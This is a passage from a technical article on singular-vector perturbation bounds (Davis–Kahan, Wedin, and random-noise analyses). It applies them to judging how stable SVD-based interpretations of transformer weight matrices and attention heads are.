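Someone comparing two saved checkpoints has both matrices and can compute the mixed gap. But they can also compute the angle directly, so they hardly need a bound. A bound is more useful for predicting what any change of a given size, such as one from a future fine-tuning run, could do to the singular subspaces of W. This requires a version of the bound whose gap depends only on the singular values of W.

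Weyl's inequality supplies it. Suppose that the kept vectors are the top k. Apply the proof with the kept values of W and the discarded values of W + E. The largest discarded value has risen by at most ‖E‖, so the mixed gap is at least σ_k − σ_{k+1} − ‖E‖. If this is positive,

sin θ_k ≤ ‖E‖/(σ_k − σ_{k+1} − ‖E‖)

Other versions have a 2 in the numerator and no subtraction. If ‖E‖ is at most half the original gap, then subtracting it leaves at least half, so the right side is at most 2‖E‖/(σ_k − σ_{k+1}). If ‖E‖ is more than half the gap, this last expression exceeds 1, and no sine does. The inequality

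sin θ_k ≤ 2‖E‖/(σ_k − σ_{k+1})

is therefore true for every E. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses it in this form for the leading eigenvectors of symmetric matrices.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, extended the idea to any block of consecutive eigenvalues λ_r to λ_s of a symmetric matrix. With k = s − r + 1,

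‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2 min(√k‖E‖, ‖E‖_F)/min(λ_{r−1} − λ_r, λ_s − λ_{s+1})

where ‖sin Θ‖_F is the Frobenius sin Θ distance and a gap beyond either end of the spectrum counts as infinite. Their proof replaces the kept eigenvalues of W + E by those of W. By Weyl's inequality, that adds at most a second ‖E‖ to the error for each vector, which explains the 2 and leaves the original gap intact. For a single vector the numerator is 2‖E‖.

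The choice in the numerator matters for low-rank changes. The mean subspace overlap equals 1 − ‖sin Θ‖_F²/k. If E has rank 1, then ‖E‖_F = ‖E‖, so the overlap is at least 1 − 4‖E‖²/(k × gap²). At a fixed gap, this bound approaches 1 as k grows, because a rank-1 change can tilt only a few directions in a large block.

For singular vectors, Yu and colleagues apply the result to WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are σ_i². The numerator gains a factor of 2σ_1 + ‖E‖, and the denominator contains differences of squared singular values. For a leading subspace, the resulting bound is weaker than the one from Wedin's theorem by a factor of (2σ_1 + ‖E‖)/(σ_k + σ_{k+1}). If σ_1 = 10, σ_k and σ_{k+1} are near 1, and ‖E‖ is small, this factor is about ten.

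Their statement also contains a mistake that affects low-rank matrices. It sets the squared singular value after the last non-zero one to minus infinity, so the bound requires no gap below a block of singular values that includes the smallest non-zero one. In the rank-1 example above, the bound would then be zero, even though v turns. The correct value is 0 whenever the matrix has directions with singular value zero, as the query-key and value-output products of attention heads do.

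Two other constants are common. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* includes a √2 because it measures the distance between two bases after rotating one to best fit the other, and this distance can be as large as √2 sin θ_k. A √k appears when an author bounds a Frobenius norm by a spectral norm.

A bound can also use the original gap without losing a factor of 2 for small angles. For symmetric matrices, a second theorem in Davis and Kahan's paper bounds sin 2θ by 2‖E‖ divided by the original gap. Yu and colleagues set it aside because sin 2θ is small near 90 degrees as well as near 0. For a leading subspace, this ambiguity disappears when ‖E‖ is below half the gap, which keeps the bound below 1. As the change grows from zero to E, the gap stays open and the angle varies continuously, so the angle cannot reach 45 degrees, where sin 2θ would be 1. According to *Sharpening the norm bound in the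 subspace perturbation theory* (2011), the 2 in the bound becomes π when the two parts of the spectrum may interleave.

The sign of the change can matter too. Seelmann (2020) splits a symmetric E into its positive and negative parts and shows that the gap stays open if the norms of the two parts add up to less than the gap's width. A change with no negative eigenvalues moves every eigenvalue up or leaves it in place, so it can't close the gap until its norm reaches the full width, whereas a change of mixed sign can close it with a norm of half that width.

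### The bound in the 3×3 example

Both theorems apply to the 3×3 example, where ‖E‖ is 0.04. For the first vector, the original gap is 0.02 and the mixed gap is 0.032. For the plane spanned by the first two vectors, both gaps are 3.98.

| Bound on the sine | First vector | Plane of the first two |
|---|---|---|
| 2‖E‖/original gap | 4, so no limit | 1.15° |
| ‖E‖/(original gap − ‖E‖) | does not apply | 0.58° |
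| ‖E‖/mixed gap | 1.24, so no limit | 0.58° |
| ‖EK‖/mixed gap | 61° | 0.50° |
| Actual angle | 32° | 0.40° |

For the first vector, every version with ‖E‖ in the numerator is vacuous, meaning it allows any angle. The sharper numerator ‖EK‖, which measures only E's effect on the kept vector, gives a bound nearly twice the actual angle. For the plane, even the crudest version limits the tilt to little more than one degree, and the sin 2θ theorem limits it to 0.58 degrees using only the original gap.

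### Gaps at the edge of a subspace

In the same example, the third singular vector turns as little as the plane spanned by the first two. The plane spanned by the first and third vectors turns by 32 degrees, because it is perpendicular to the second vector, which turns by that much. The gap that matters for this plane is the 0.02 between the singular values 5.00 and 4.98. The example therefore contradicts both halves of the rule, sometimes used as a summary, that singular vectors are unstable and singular subspaces are stable.

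A subspace spanned by the leading singular vectors needs a gap only below its smallest singular value, while one spanned by an interior block also needs a gap above its largest. Suppose the singular values are 5.01, 5.00, 4.98 and 1.00. The second and third values are well separated from the fourth, but the first is only 0.01 above the second, so a small change to the matrix can mix the first vector into the plane spanned by the second and third. The first three vectors together span a stable subspace because 4.98 is far from 1.00.

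Wedin also proves a bound for interior blocks. The numerator is still the larger of two residual norms, but the bound has a constant of √2. The bound for symmetric matrices doesn't need this constant because adding a multiple of the identity can center the block on zero, a shift that isn't possible for singular values. Wedin instead splits the discarded directions into those with larger singular values than the block and those with smaller ones. The kept subspace can tilt towards each group by an angle whose sine is at most ε/δ. The groups are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sine of the combined tilt is at most √2ε/δ. If W has unused directions, the distance from the block to zero also counts as a lower gap.

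When a spectrum is densely packed, the gap at any cut is very small. In a 768×768 matrix whose singular values are evenly spaced from 2 down to 1, for example, neighbours differ by about 0.0013. If ‖E‖ = 0.01, then 2‖E‖/gap is about 15 wherever the cut falls, so choosing 50 or 500 vectors instead of one does not help.

Even then, Wedin's theorem can give some guarantees, because it does not require the two kept sets to have the same size. One can compare a single new vector with a larger old subspace. The relevant gap is then between that vector's new singular value and the first old singular value outside the subspace. In the evenly spaced matrix, σ_1 is 0.065 above σ_51. After allowing for a drop of 0.01 in σ_1, the new u_1 must lie within 10.4 degrees of the span of the old u_1 to u_50. By the same calculation, each of the top 27 new left vectors lies within 30 degrees of that span. Lyu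 and Wang prove a related bound, in which the vectors with the largest singular values leave the leading subspace least, but it assumes a gap at the cutoff. Wedin's theorem can therefore sometimes bound a new vector's angle to a broad old subspace while giving no guarantee for the subspace as a whole, or for the vector's angle to any single old vector.

### Vacuous bounds and actual rotation

The theorems give only upper bounds, so the singular vectors may not rotate even when the bound is vacuous. For example, rescaling the 3×3 matrix by a factor of 1.008 gives E = 0.008W. The spectral norm of E is 0.04, the gap is 0.02 and the bound is a vacuous 4, all as before, but no singular vector moves. More generally, adding any linear combination of the matrices u_iv_iᵀ changes the singular values but not the set of singular directions, although the directions may change order or sign.

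At the other extreme, some changes turn the vectors as far as the theorem allows. Suppose we rotate the first two axes of the 3×3 matrix by 30 degrees and keep all three singular values. The change has −0.005 and 0.005 on the diagonal of the upper-left block, 0.0087 in the block's two off-diagonal places, and zeros elsewhere, and its spectral norm is 0.01. The discarded singular values are unchanged, so the mixed gap for the first vector is still 0.02, and the bound on the sine is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The first vector turns by exactly 30 degrees, which meets this bound, while the plane stays fixed. Yu and colleagues use a rotation of this kind to show that their own bound is within a factor of 2 of the true value when the two subspaces are close.

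They also show that the constant 2 is necessary in general. Suppose a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 changes to one with entries 2 − η and 2, for a small positive η. The largest change to an entry is 1 + η, slightly more than half the original gap, yet the leading eigenvector rotates by 90 degrees because the order of the two values has reversed. With any constant below 2, the bound would fail here for small enough η.

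A vacuous bound can also result from a crude estimate. *Sharp error bounds for Ritz vectors and approximate singular vectors* (Nakatsukasa, 2018) gives sharper bounds for approximate eigenvectors and singular vectors computed from a smaller subspace. These bounds use information that is available or easy to estimate, and they can show that a vector is accurate even when the sin θ theorem guarantees no accuracy.

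Someone who has interpreted v_1 cannot tell from a vacuous bound whether v_1 will survive a change of that size. Showing that v_1 is unstable requires a measured angle or a calculation with the actual E. An informative bound requires a wide gap. Tran and Vu calculate that guaranteeing a sine of at most 0.01 with the constant π/2 requires a gap of about 157‖E‖.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on ‖E‖. If a leading singular vector with a gap of 2 has turned by 60 degrees, then 2‖E‖/2 must be at least sin 60°, so ‖E‖ ≥ 0.87. The weights therefore changed substantially relative to the gap, and near-degeneracy cannot explain the rotation. With a gap of 0.02, the same rotation would require only ‖E‖ ≥ 0.0087.

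The simplest bounds use the full norm ‖E‖, whereas the exact formulas contain only the entries of E that link kept directions to discarded ones. For random changes, these entries are usually much smaller than ‖E‖, which is one reason Wedin's bound can be far too pessimistic under random noise, as *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) points out.

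## Random changes and the limits of worst-case bounds

Independent noise spreads its strength over all pairs of directions, so it usually turns singular vectors much less than the Davis–Kahan and Wedin bounds allow.

### The coupling between two fixed directions

Let E be an n×n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation τ. For large n, ‖E‖ is close to 2τ√n. If two unit vectors u and v are fixed before E is drawn, their coupling uᵀEv is a weighted sum of the entries of E. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the coupling is Gaussian with standard deviation τ for every n. For n = 4096, ‖E‖ is about 128 times as large as a typical coupling.

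The norm of E is the maximum of uᵀEv over all unit vectors u and v, and the pair that reaches it depends on E. It is much larger than the couplings u_iᵀEv_j because the singular vectors of W do not depend on E. Even the largest of the 16.8 million couplings is only about 5.5τ.

O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2018) argue in *Random Perturbation and Matrix Sparsification and Completion* that the worst-case bound is loose for random E because it combines two results that are each sharp on their own, Weyl's inequality and the norm of a random matrix. ‖W + E‖ can equal ‖W‖ + ‖E‖ only if W and E share leading singular vectors, and those of a random E are nearly perpendicular to u_1. The argument weakens as more singular vectors of W are considered, because a leading singular vector of E may well lie close to the span of u_1 to u_j when j is large. Their results therefore concern matrices that have low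 rank or whose singular values after the first few are negligible.

### An estimate for a 4096×4096 matrix

A full-rank matrix with no large gaps is the harder case. Suppose W is 4096×4096 with singular values equally spaced from 0 to R, and E is Gaussian, independent of W, with ‖E‖ = 0.01R. The spacing is s = R/4095, so ‖E‖ is about 41 spacings. The bound 2‖E‖/gap is then 82, which is vacuous for each individual singular vector and for every cut. But the standard deviation of E's entries, τ = ‖E‖/128, is only 0.32 of a spacing.

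The first-order formula turns this into an angle. The couplings a = u_jᵀEv_i and b = u_iᵀEv_j are independent, so a + b has variance 2τ². Away from the bottom of the spectrum the term with σ_i + σ_j is negligible, and the component of the new u_i along u_j has variance τ²/(2(σ_i − σ_j)²). An interior vector has one neighbour on each side at distances s, 2s, 3s and so on. Adding up the variances gives an expected squared rotation of

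(τ²/s²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (τ²/s²)(π²/6) ≈ 0.102 × 1.645 ≈ 0.168

The square root is 0.41 radians, or roughly 24 degrees, and the right singular vectors turn by the same typical amount. The leading vector has neighbours on one side only, which reduces its angle to about 17 degrees.

The two nearest neighbours contribute 61% of the squared rotation. Vectors more than ten places away contribute so little that the old u_i lies within about 6 degrees of the span of the 21 new vectors ranked i − 10 to i + 10. Most of the top 50 singular vectors typically turn by more than 20 degrees, but the subspace they span has a mean overlap of 0.994 with the original, calculated by summing the same variances over all pairs with one vector in the top 50 and one outside.

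A small-angle formula is less accurate at an angle as large as 0.41 radians (about 24 degrees). The noise also moves each singular value by about 0.32 times the spacing between neighbouring values. In roughly 13% of neighbouring pairs, this leaves the two values less than half a spacing apart or reverses their order. The singular vectors of those pairs turn much further than 24 degrees, and many others turn less.

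Allez, Bun and Bouchaud (2014), in *The Eigenvectors of Gaussian Matrices with an External Source*, go beyond first order for symmetric matrices, by a partly heuristic argument. If the eigenvalues are evenly spaced and stay near their places, the mean squared cosine between an old eigenvector and the new one of the same rank is

∫ exp(−2π²qξ(1 − ξ)) dξ, with ξ running from 0 to 1

where q is the variance of a coupling divided by the squared spacing. For singular vectors the relevant coupling is (a + b)/2, so q = τ²/(2s²) = 0.051. The integral is then 0.848, which corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of noise.

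| ‖E‖/R | ‖E‖ in spacings | τ in spacings | First-order angle | Angle from the integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.1 | 0.032 | 2.4° | 2.4° |
| 0.01 | 41 | 0.32 | 24° | 23° |
| 0.03 | 123 | 0.96 | 71° | 58° |
| 0.1 | 410 | 3.2 | 235° | 82° |

In the first row, Wedin's bound is vacuous, yet the vectors barely move. Random noise mixes neighbouring vectors thoroughly once τ reaches the spacing, which happens when ‖E‖ is about 2R/√n, or 3% of R. A worst-case change can mix them as thoroughly with a norm of about R/n, or 0.02% of R.

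In the last row, an old vector is almost perpendicular to the new vector of the same rank, but it has not spread over the whole space. For noise of this strength, half of its squared length lies in the new vectors within 16 ranks of its own, according to the formula of Allez and colleagues. Each old vector spreads over a sizeable fraction of the new ones only when the noise is comparable to the width of the spectrum. In *Eigenvector Dynamics*, Allez and Bouchaud (2012) use this locality to measure how much wider a block of new eigenvectors must be than a block of consecutive old ones to contain most of it. This works even when old and new blocks of equal width differ at their edges.

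### Low-rank matrices with noise

The query-key and value-output products of attention heads have low rank. For such matrices, the first-order formula splits the rotation of a singular vector u_i into two parts. The rotation towards the other r − 1 singular vectors with non-zero singular values is at most about τ√r/gap. The rotation towards the n − r directions with singular value zero is about τ√n/σ_i, or half of ‖E‖/σ_i, because there are many such directions and the gap to each is σ_i. To first order, u_i therefore changes little if σ_i is large compared with ‖E‖ and the gap to the other non-zero singular values is large compared with τ√r, which is much smaller than ‖E‖.

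In *Random Perturbation of Low Rank Matrices* (2013), O'Rourke, Vu and Wang proved a bound of this form for noise whose couplings between fixed directions are rarely large. Noise with independent, bounded, mean-zero entries satisfies this condition, as do some matrices with dependent entries, such as a random orthogonal matrix. Ke Wang sharpened the bound for Gaussian noise in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*. Tran and Vu assume nothing about randomness and measure the couplings instead. The table shows what replaces ‖E‖/gap in each theorem for the subspace of the top k singular vectors. It omits constant factors, except in the last column of the last row.

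| Theorem | Replacement for ‖E‖/gap | Gap still required |
|---|---|---|
| O'Rourke and colleagues: rank r, entries of size about 1 | √k (√r/gap + ‖E‖/σ_k + ‖E‖²/(σ_k × gap)) | √k |
| Wang: rank r, m×n Gaussian noise, σ_k well above ‖E‖ | τ√k √(r + log(m + n))/gap + ‖E‖/σ_k | τr√(r + log(m + n)) |
| Tran and Vu: any E | (‖E‖/σ_k) log(6σ_1/gap) + r²x/gap | 4‖E‖, but at most σ_k/4 |

In the last row, r is the number of singular values above σ_k/2, and x is the largest absolute coupling u_iᵀEv_j among the first r vectors.

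Bhardwaj and Vu (2023), in *Matrix Perturbation*, give an example in which random noise permits a smaller gap than the classical theorem requires. If W has constant rank and entries of order 1, its non-zero singular values are of order n, whereas Gaussian noise with τ = 1 has norm 2√n. A gap a little above √(log n) is then enough to keep the leading vector stable, while the classical theorem requires a gap well above √n. *Eigenvector Under Random Perturbation* (2017) allows a gap slightly above log² n if the leading eigenvalue is slightly above n log n. Its heuristic explanation is that noise disturbs all the eigenvectors mildly instead of a few severely.

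O'Rourke and colleagues also ran a simulation with a 400×400 matrix of rank 2, singular values 200 and 192, and noise entries of ±1. Here ‖E‖ is about 40 and the gap is 8, so the classical bound on the sine is 10, which is vacuous because a sine never exceeds 1. In 400 trials, the sine of the leading vector's angle was almost always below 0.2. The first-order formula predicts a typical value of 0.13, combining 0.09 from the second singular vector and 0.10 from the 398 unused directions.

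Their theorem does not explain this result, because its third term is 40²/(200 × 8) = 1 before any constant is applied. They were unsure whether this term was necessary. It accounts for indirect coupling, in which E maps one singular vector to an unused direction and Eᵀ maps that direction back to another singular vector. With independent noise, the contributions from the many unused directions mostly cancel, and Wang's analysis removes the term for Gaussian noise. The other two terms are necessary in some form, because under Gaussian noise no estimator of the singular vectors can have error below the order of τ/gap, and with high probability at least one of u_1 and v_1 turns by an amount of order ‖E‖/σ_1.

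The value of the improvement depends heavily on the rank. For rank 8 in 4096 dimensions, Wang's gap requirement is 33τ before constants, about a quarter of ‖E‖. For rank 64 it is 547τ, more than four times ‖E‖, and Wedin's theorem is already informative at that gap. Wang states one version with explicit constants, chosen for convenience in the proof, which requires a gap of more than 500‖E‖ for rank 8. The theorem shows how the error scales as matrices grow, but it cannot certify a singular vector in a weight matrix of this size.

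Tran and Vu's bound has a similar limitation. It replaces ‖E‖ with x in the term containing the gap, but it still requires a gap of at least 4‖E‖, and at that gap the simplest classical bound already limits the sine to 1/3. Its leading constant is 24√2, or about 34. Even if x were zero, the bound would beat 1/3 at that gap only when σ_k exceeded about 700‖E‖. It improves on the classical bound when σ_k is very large compared with both ‖E‖ and the gap to the next singular value.

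MLP matrices are usually rectangular, and the left and right singular subspaces of a rectangular matrix can respond differently to noise. *Singular Subspace Perturbation Bounds via Rectangular Random Matrix Diffusions* (Lai and Mangoubi, 2025) bounds the change in the right singular subspace when Gaussian noise E is added to an m×d matrix with m > d. The bound depends on √d instead of √m, which makes it smaller by a factor of 2 for a 3072×768 matrix. It requires every gap among the top k + 1 singular values to be several times ‖E‖, so it doesn't apply when some of these values are clustered, even if the whole cluster belongs to the subspace.

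None of these theorems covers the evenly spaced matrix, which has full rank and gaps of 1/41 of ‖E‖. The 24-degree estimate relies on the first-order formula and the calculation by Allez and colleagues.

### Whether training behaves like random noise

Training updates are not independent of the weights. For a layer that computes y = Wx, each training example contributes a multiple of gxᵀ to the gradient, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to y. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the example changes the coupling between v_i and u_j by the same multiple of −η(u_jᵀg)(xᵀv_i). Both x and g depend on the data and the rest of the network, and g usually also depends on W. If the inputs lie mostly along a few right singular vectors and the derivatives mostly along a few left ones, the couplings between those vectors will be far larger than τ.

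An update is not adversarial either, since the training objective contains no term for rotating singular vectors. Weight decay, which is common, only rescales W and so does not rotate them. The noise from sampling small batches of data, which *From SGD to Spectra* models, is closer to the random case, but it consists of the same products gxᵀ and need not be equally strong in all directions.

The norm of an update cannot settle which case applies. Take rank-1 updates E = εpqᵀ to the evenly spaced matrix, with unit vectors p and q and ε = 0.01R. If p and q are random, a typical coupling is ε/n, or 0.01 of a spacing, and an interior vector turns by about 0.7 degrees. If p = u_j and q = v_i for two neighbours in the interior, the coupling is 41 spacings, and by the exact two-vector formula both pairs turn by about 44 degrees while all the other vectors stay where they are. Gaussian noise of the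 same spectral norm gives 24 degrees. (A low-rank update that is strong enough compared with the singular values of W can also create a new leading vector, which a later section covers.)

The matrix M = UᵀEV holds the components of the update E in the old singular basis, with entries, or couplings, M_ij = u_iᵀEv_j. For a square n×n matrix, M has the same Frobenius norm as E, so the root-mean-square coupling is ‖E‖_F/n for any update, trained or random. This average is therefore uninformative. The important quantity is the size of the entries for pairs with close singular values, which lie near the diagonal of M.

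For each such pair, one can compare |M_ij + M_ji|/2 with |σ_i − σ_j|. The ratio is the first-order estimate of how far the two vectors turn towards each other, and the pair is near-degenerate when it is 1 or more. Flipping the signs of u_i and v_i together does not affect it. Several outcomes are possible:

- If the entries near the diagonal are about ‖E‖_F/n in size and unrelated to one another, the random estimate applies.
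- If they are much larger, the rotation moves towards the worst case.
- If they are much smaller, the vectors are steadier than they would be under noise of the same size.
- If M_ij and M_ji tend to be equal, the rotation grows by a factor of √2 even at the same size, which would raise the first-order estimate of 24 degrees to 33.

One control is to multiply E on the left and right by random orthogonal matrices. This preserves its singular values, and so both norms, but destroys any relation to W. If the real update has larger entries near the diagonal of M than the randomized copies do, its dependence on the weights and data turns the singular vectors further than unrelated changes with the same singular values would.

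The same measurements can be used in theorems that do not require Gaussian noise. Tran and Vu's x is the largest entry in the upper-left r×r block of M. For a matrix of rank r, Wang gives a bound that uses only ‖E‖ and L, the norm of the r×r block of M corresponding to the non-zero singular values. This bound requires a gap of at least 2L. If L is close to ‖E‖, the update lines up with the singular vectors of W, and the bound improves little on Wedin's.

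Whether a weight change looks like noise may also depend on how many training steps it covers. Couplings from independent steps partly cancel, so their sum grows like the square root of the number of steps, while the sum of couplings that keep the same sign grows in proportion to the number of steps. A single update can therefore look like noise even though the accumulated change does not, so M should be computed from the two checkpoints being compared.

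## Gaps in trained weights and claims about single singular vectors

Since 2022, interpretability researchers have used the SVD to read meanings directly from a transformer's weights. The method multiplies a singular vector that lies in the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn the stream's final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens often share a theme. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the method's developers found 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors highly interpretable. Deleting one of these vectors from the weights mostly affected the scores of related tokens.

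An early objection was based on a plot of the singular values of one head's value-output product, where nearly all of them appeared to be about 10 or about 0. If so, the vectors with values near 10 would form one large cluster, and the SVD's choice of directions within it would be almost arbitrary. One of the developers replied that the plot was misleading because the product has rank 64, and the drop to zero after the 64th value had stretched the logarithmic axis so far that differences among the first 64 disappeared. With the plot cut off at 64, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none was very close to its neighbours.

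The reply rules out one large cluster, but even spacing on a logarithmic scale doesn't make all the vectors equally stable. Suppose the 64 values fall from 10 to 0.6, each 4.4% smaller than the one before. The first gap is then 0.44 and the last is 0.027. By the two-vector formula, a coupling of 0.03 between neighbours would rotate the first pair by about 4 degrees and the last pair by about 33. A plot of singular values doesn't show whether such a coupling is realistic, because that depends on the change being considered, such as a round of fine-tuning.

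The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a module that implements the method, warns that numerical instability makes its results inconsistent across devices. A flipped sign is a plausible cause, since it would replace a vector's list of top tokens with the list for the opposite direction. Near-ties between singular values are an unlikely cause if the values are spaced as above, because single-precision rounding would then turn even the least stable vector by only about a thousandth of a degree. The documentation also says that the library's default settings don't reproduce the original results very well. Those settings rescale and center some weights without changing the model's predictions, but rescaling a matrix generally changes its singular vectors.

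### Spacing in heads and in full matrices

A head's query-key or value-output product has only 64 non-zero singular values in GPT-2 and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. An MLP matrix usually has as many as the residual stream has dimensions, so its singular values are much closer together. The table shows the gap between consecutive values if every spectrum fell steadily from 10 to 0.6, as in the example.

| Matrix | Non-zero singular values | Drop from one to the next |
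|---|---|---|
| Head in GPT-2 medium | 64 | 4.4% |
| Head in Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 2.2% |
| MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 0.27% |
| MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.07% |

Real MLP spectra fall less steadily than this. Most of their values sit in a dense middle, the bulk, which a random matrix often models better. If an m×n matrix with m ≥ n has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, its singular values fill the range from s(√m − √n) to s(√m + √n), distributed according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. The range is 2s√n wide and holds n values, so the average spacing is 2s/√n.

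For n = 4096, the average spacing is 0.031s. Gaussian noise with entries 1% as large as those of the matrix has a standard deviation τ of 0.32 spacings, the same ratio as in the evenly spaced matrix of the previous section, and again turns a typical bulk vector by about 24 degrees. For n = 768, noise of the same relative size turns a typical bulk vector by about 10 degrees. In the densest part of the bulk, the spacing is about a fifth smaller than average, so the vectors turn further.

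### Where trained spectra depart from a random matrix

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The results show which parts of a full matrix's spectrum look random. They don't show the spacing of singular values within a single head's product, because each attention matrix contains all the heads of a layer.

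The attention-output matrices stayed closest to the law. In the tenth block of Pythia, the attention-output matrix had its whole spectrum inside the random range. The query, key and value matrices had outliers above the range, and the value matrices had more of them in a late block than in an early one. Several MLP matrices, including both of Pythia's and BERT's input matrix, had outliers above and below the range. In Llama, the two MLP matrices that read from the residual stream had outliers below the range, but the one that writes to it did not.

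The shape of a matrix helps explain the low outliers. For a rectangular matrix, the random range of singular values has a positive lower limit, s(√m − √n). Training can push a singular value below this limit, which suppresses the corresponding input direction relative to the others. A square matrix can't have low outliers because its random range extends down to zero.

To test whether the outliers reflect learning, Staats and colleagues compared the right singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. For each singular vector, they recorded the highest cosine with any eigenvector. In the MLP input matrix of BERT's tenth block, this cosine exceeded 0.5 among the outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in the bulk. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, it would be only about 0.12.

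A high cosine is evidence about a single direction, because mixing a vector with its neighbours would usually lower the cosine. The low cosines in the bulk are harder to interpret. They could mean that the bulk contains no learned information about the inputs, or that the SVD has mixed the relevant directions. An eigenvector that lay entirely within the span of 500 bulk vectors, spread evenly over them, would have a cosine of only 0.045 with each. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix can also be unstable, since some of its eigenvalues may be close together.

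Staats and colleagues then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of a given type. For every type, removing the largest tenth caused the biggest increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For the query, key and value matrices, the increase was steadily smaller for tenths with smaller singular values. For the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths.

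Removing the smallest singular values from BERT before fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relies on the corresponding directions. Fine-tuning may instead adapt to whatever directions remain, so a model that loses the smallest ones beforehand can compensate.

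Removing a tenth of the singular values deletes a subspace of about 100 dimensions in Pythia-410M. The result hardly depends on how vectors mix within that subspace, so it is good evidence that a region of the spectrum matters but little evidence about any one vector. Claims about single vectors are most plausible for outlying singular values, which have fewer neighbors in the spectrum. Even these claims depend on the individual gaps between singular values, which a histogram doesn't show.

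### Why singular vectors might align with features

The strongest argument for interpreting single singular vectors comes from Franco and colleagues, who ask why an attention head's singular vectors should align with features. They use "feature" to mean a direction that represents a concept and that the model uses. They study a toy model in which each token is a sum of features and an attention head scores pairs of tokens. They train both the features and the head. One part of the loss rewards recovering the features from the token, and the other rewards attending to a token when the querying token contains one feature of a chosen pair and the attended token contains the other.

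With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one chosen pair of features, training produced a query-key product with a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector matched the first feature of the pair, and the right singular vector matched the second. The two chosen features became perpendicular to all the others, whereas without the attention head the features formed opposite pairs along ten axes.

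A theorem covers the head's half of this result. Let x and y be the chosen features, and let Σ_X and Σ_Y be the sums of ffᵀ over all features f that can appear in the querying and attended tokens. The target attention comes from the matrix

Ω_T = α(Σ_X⁻¹x)(Σ_Y⁻¹y)ᵀ

where α is a positive constant. The loss is smallest only when the trained head's attention equals the target attention. Two sets of scores give the same attention only if they differ by a constant, and subtracting one attended token's score from the others removes that constant. Averaging the remaining equations over random tokens leaves Ω_T as the only solution for the trained matrix. Its singular vectors are proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x and Σ_Y⁻¹y, and they equal the features themselves, up to scale, when the features spread evenly in all directions.

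The target matrix already has rank 1, so the theorem shows that training recovers a structure that the setup specifies. The gap is also as large as possible, since the second singular value is zero. A second theorem uses Wedin's bound to allow features that spread unevenly. If the unevenness has the same spectral norm e on both sides, the bound is informative only for e below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated e at between 10 and 55 in GPT-2, using the directions learned by sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for features, so the theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-2. Alignment in the toy model was much more robust than the theorem guarantees. When they imposed distortions of this size, the mean cosine between features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

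Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so several feature pairs can align with them at once only if the features on each side are nearly perpendicular too. Training produced this arrangement in a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs. In a smaller run, training proceeded roughly one pair at a time, starting with the pair with the largest target score. A third theorem helps explain why the features become perpendicular. It assumes that the first pair has already aligned, that σ_1 > σ_2, and that some perpendicular arrangement fits the target attention as well as any other. Under these assumptions, a penalty on overlap between features makes the second attended feature perpendicular to the first.

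### What equal targets would do

All of these runs with several pairs used a different target score for each pair. The 20 targets ran from 26 down to 7 in steps of 1, and most of the robustness tests used 24, 21, 18 and 15. The singular values of the trained head followed the targets, so the experiment itself created the gaps that make the vectors well defined.

Suppose instead that two pairs, (x_1, y_1) and (x_2, y_2), have the same target t, that the features on each side are orthonormal, and that the head learns

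Ω = t(x_1y_1ᵀ + x_2y_2ᵀ)

The two singular values are equal, so any common rotation of the two pairs gives a valid SVD. One choice is

u_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/√2, v_1 = (y_1 + y_2)/√2

u_2 = (x_1 − x_2)/√2, v_2 = (y_1 − y_2)/√2

Each singular vector now has a cosine of 0.71 with two features. The head still matches x_1 with y_1 and x_2 with y_2 perfectly, but the SVD no longer shows these pairings.

This can produce false readings. Suppose the querying token is x_1 and the attended token is y_2, a mismatched pair that should score zero. The first singular pair contributes t/2 and the second contributes −t/2, so the total is zero. Someone who looked only at the first singular pair would wrongly conclude that the head had found a match.

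If the 20 targets were equal and the basis were chosen at random, each singular vector's highest cosine with any feature would be just under 0.5. Training wouldn't produce exact ties, since random initialization and sampling noise would separate the singular values slightly. But that same randomness would then determine the singular vectors, so different random seeds should give different ones. Setting the targets equal in the toy model would test this prediction, as would shrinking the steps between them until alignment fails.

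It is not known how often real heads have nearly equal targets. Features differ greatly in how often they occur and how much they help prediction, which favours distinct singular values. But if a head treats a family of features alike, for example by matching each of several names with itself, there is little reason for their strengths to differ. The SVD should then recover the family's subspace but not the individual features.

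A head can also have more chosen pairs than dimensions. Franco and colleagues tested this with a head of dimension 5 and up to 10 pairs, again with declining targets. The pairs with the lowest targets all shared the last singular vector, while most of the others each had their own. A singular vector can therefore combine several features even when its gap is wide, because the head has too few dimensions to give each pair its own vector.

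### Sparse attention in GPT-2 and Pythia

The features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment. If each singular pair detects one pair of features, and only a few such features are present, then only a few singular pairs should contribute to the head's score. They check this on the difference between an attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens, which is a sum of one term per singular pair.

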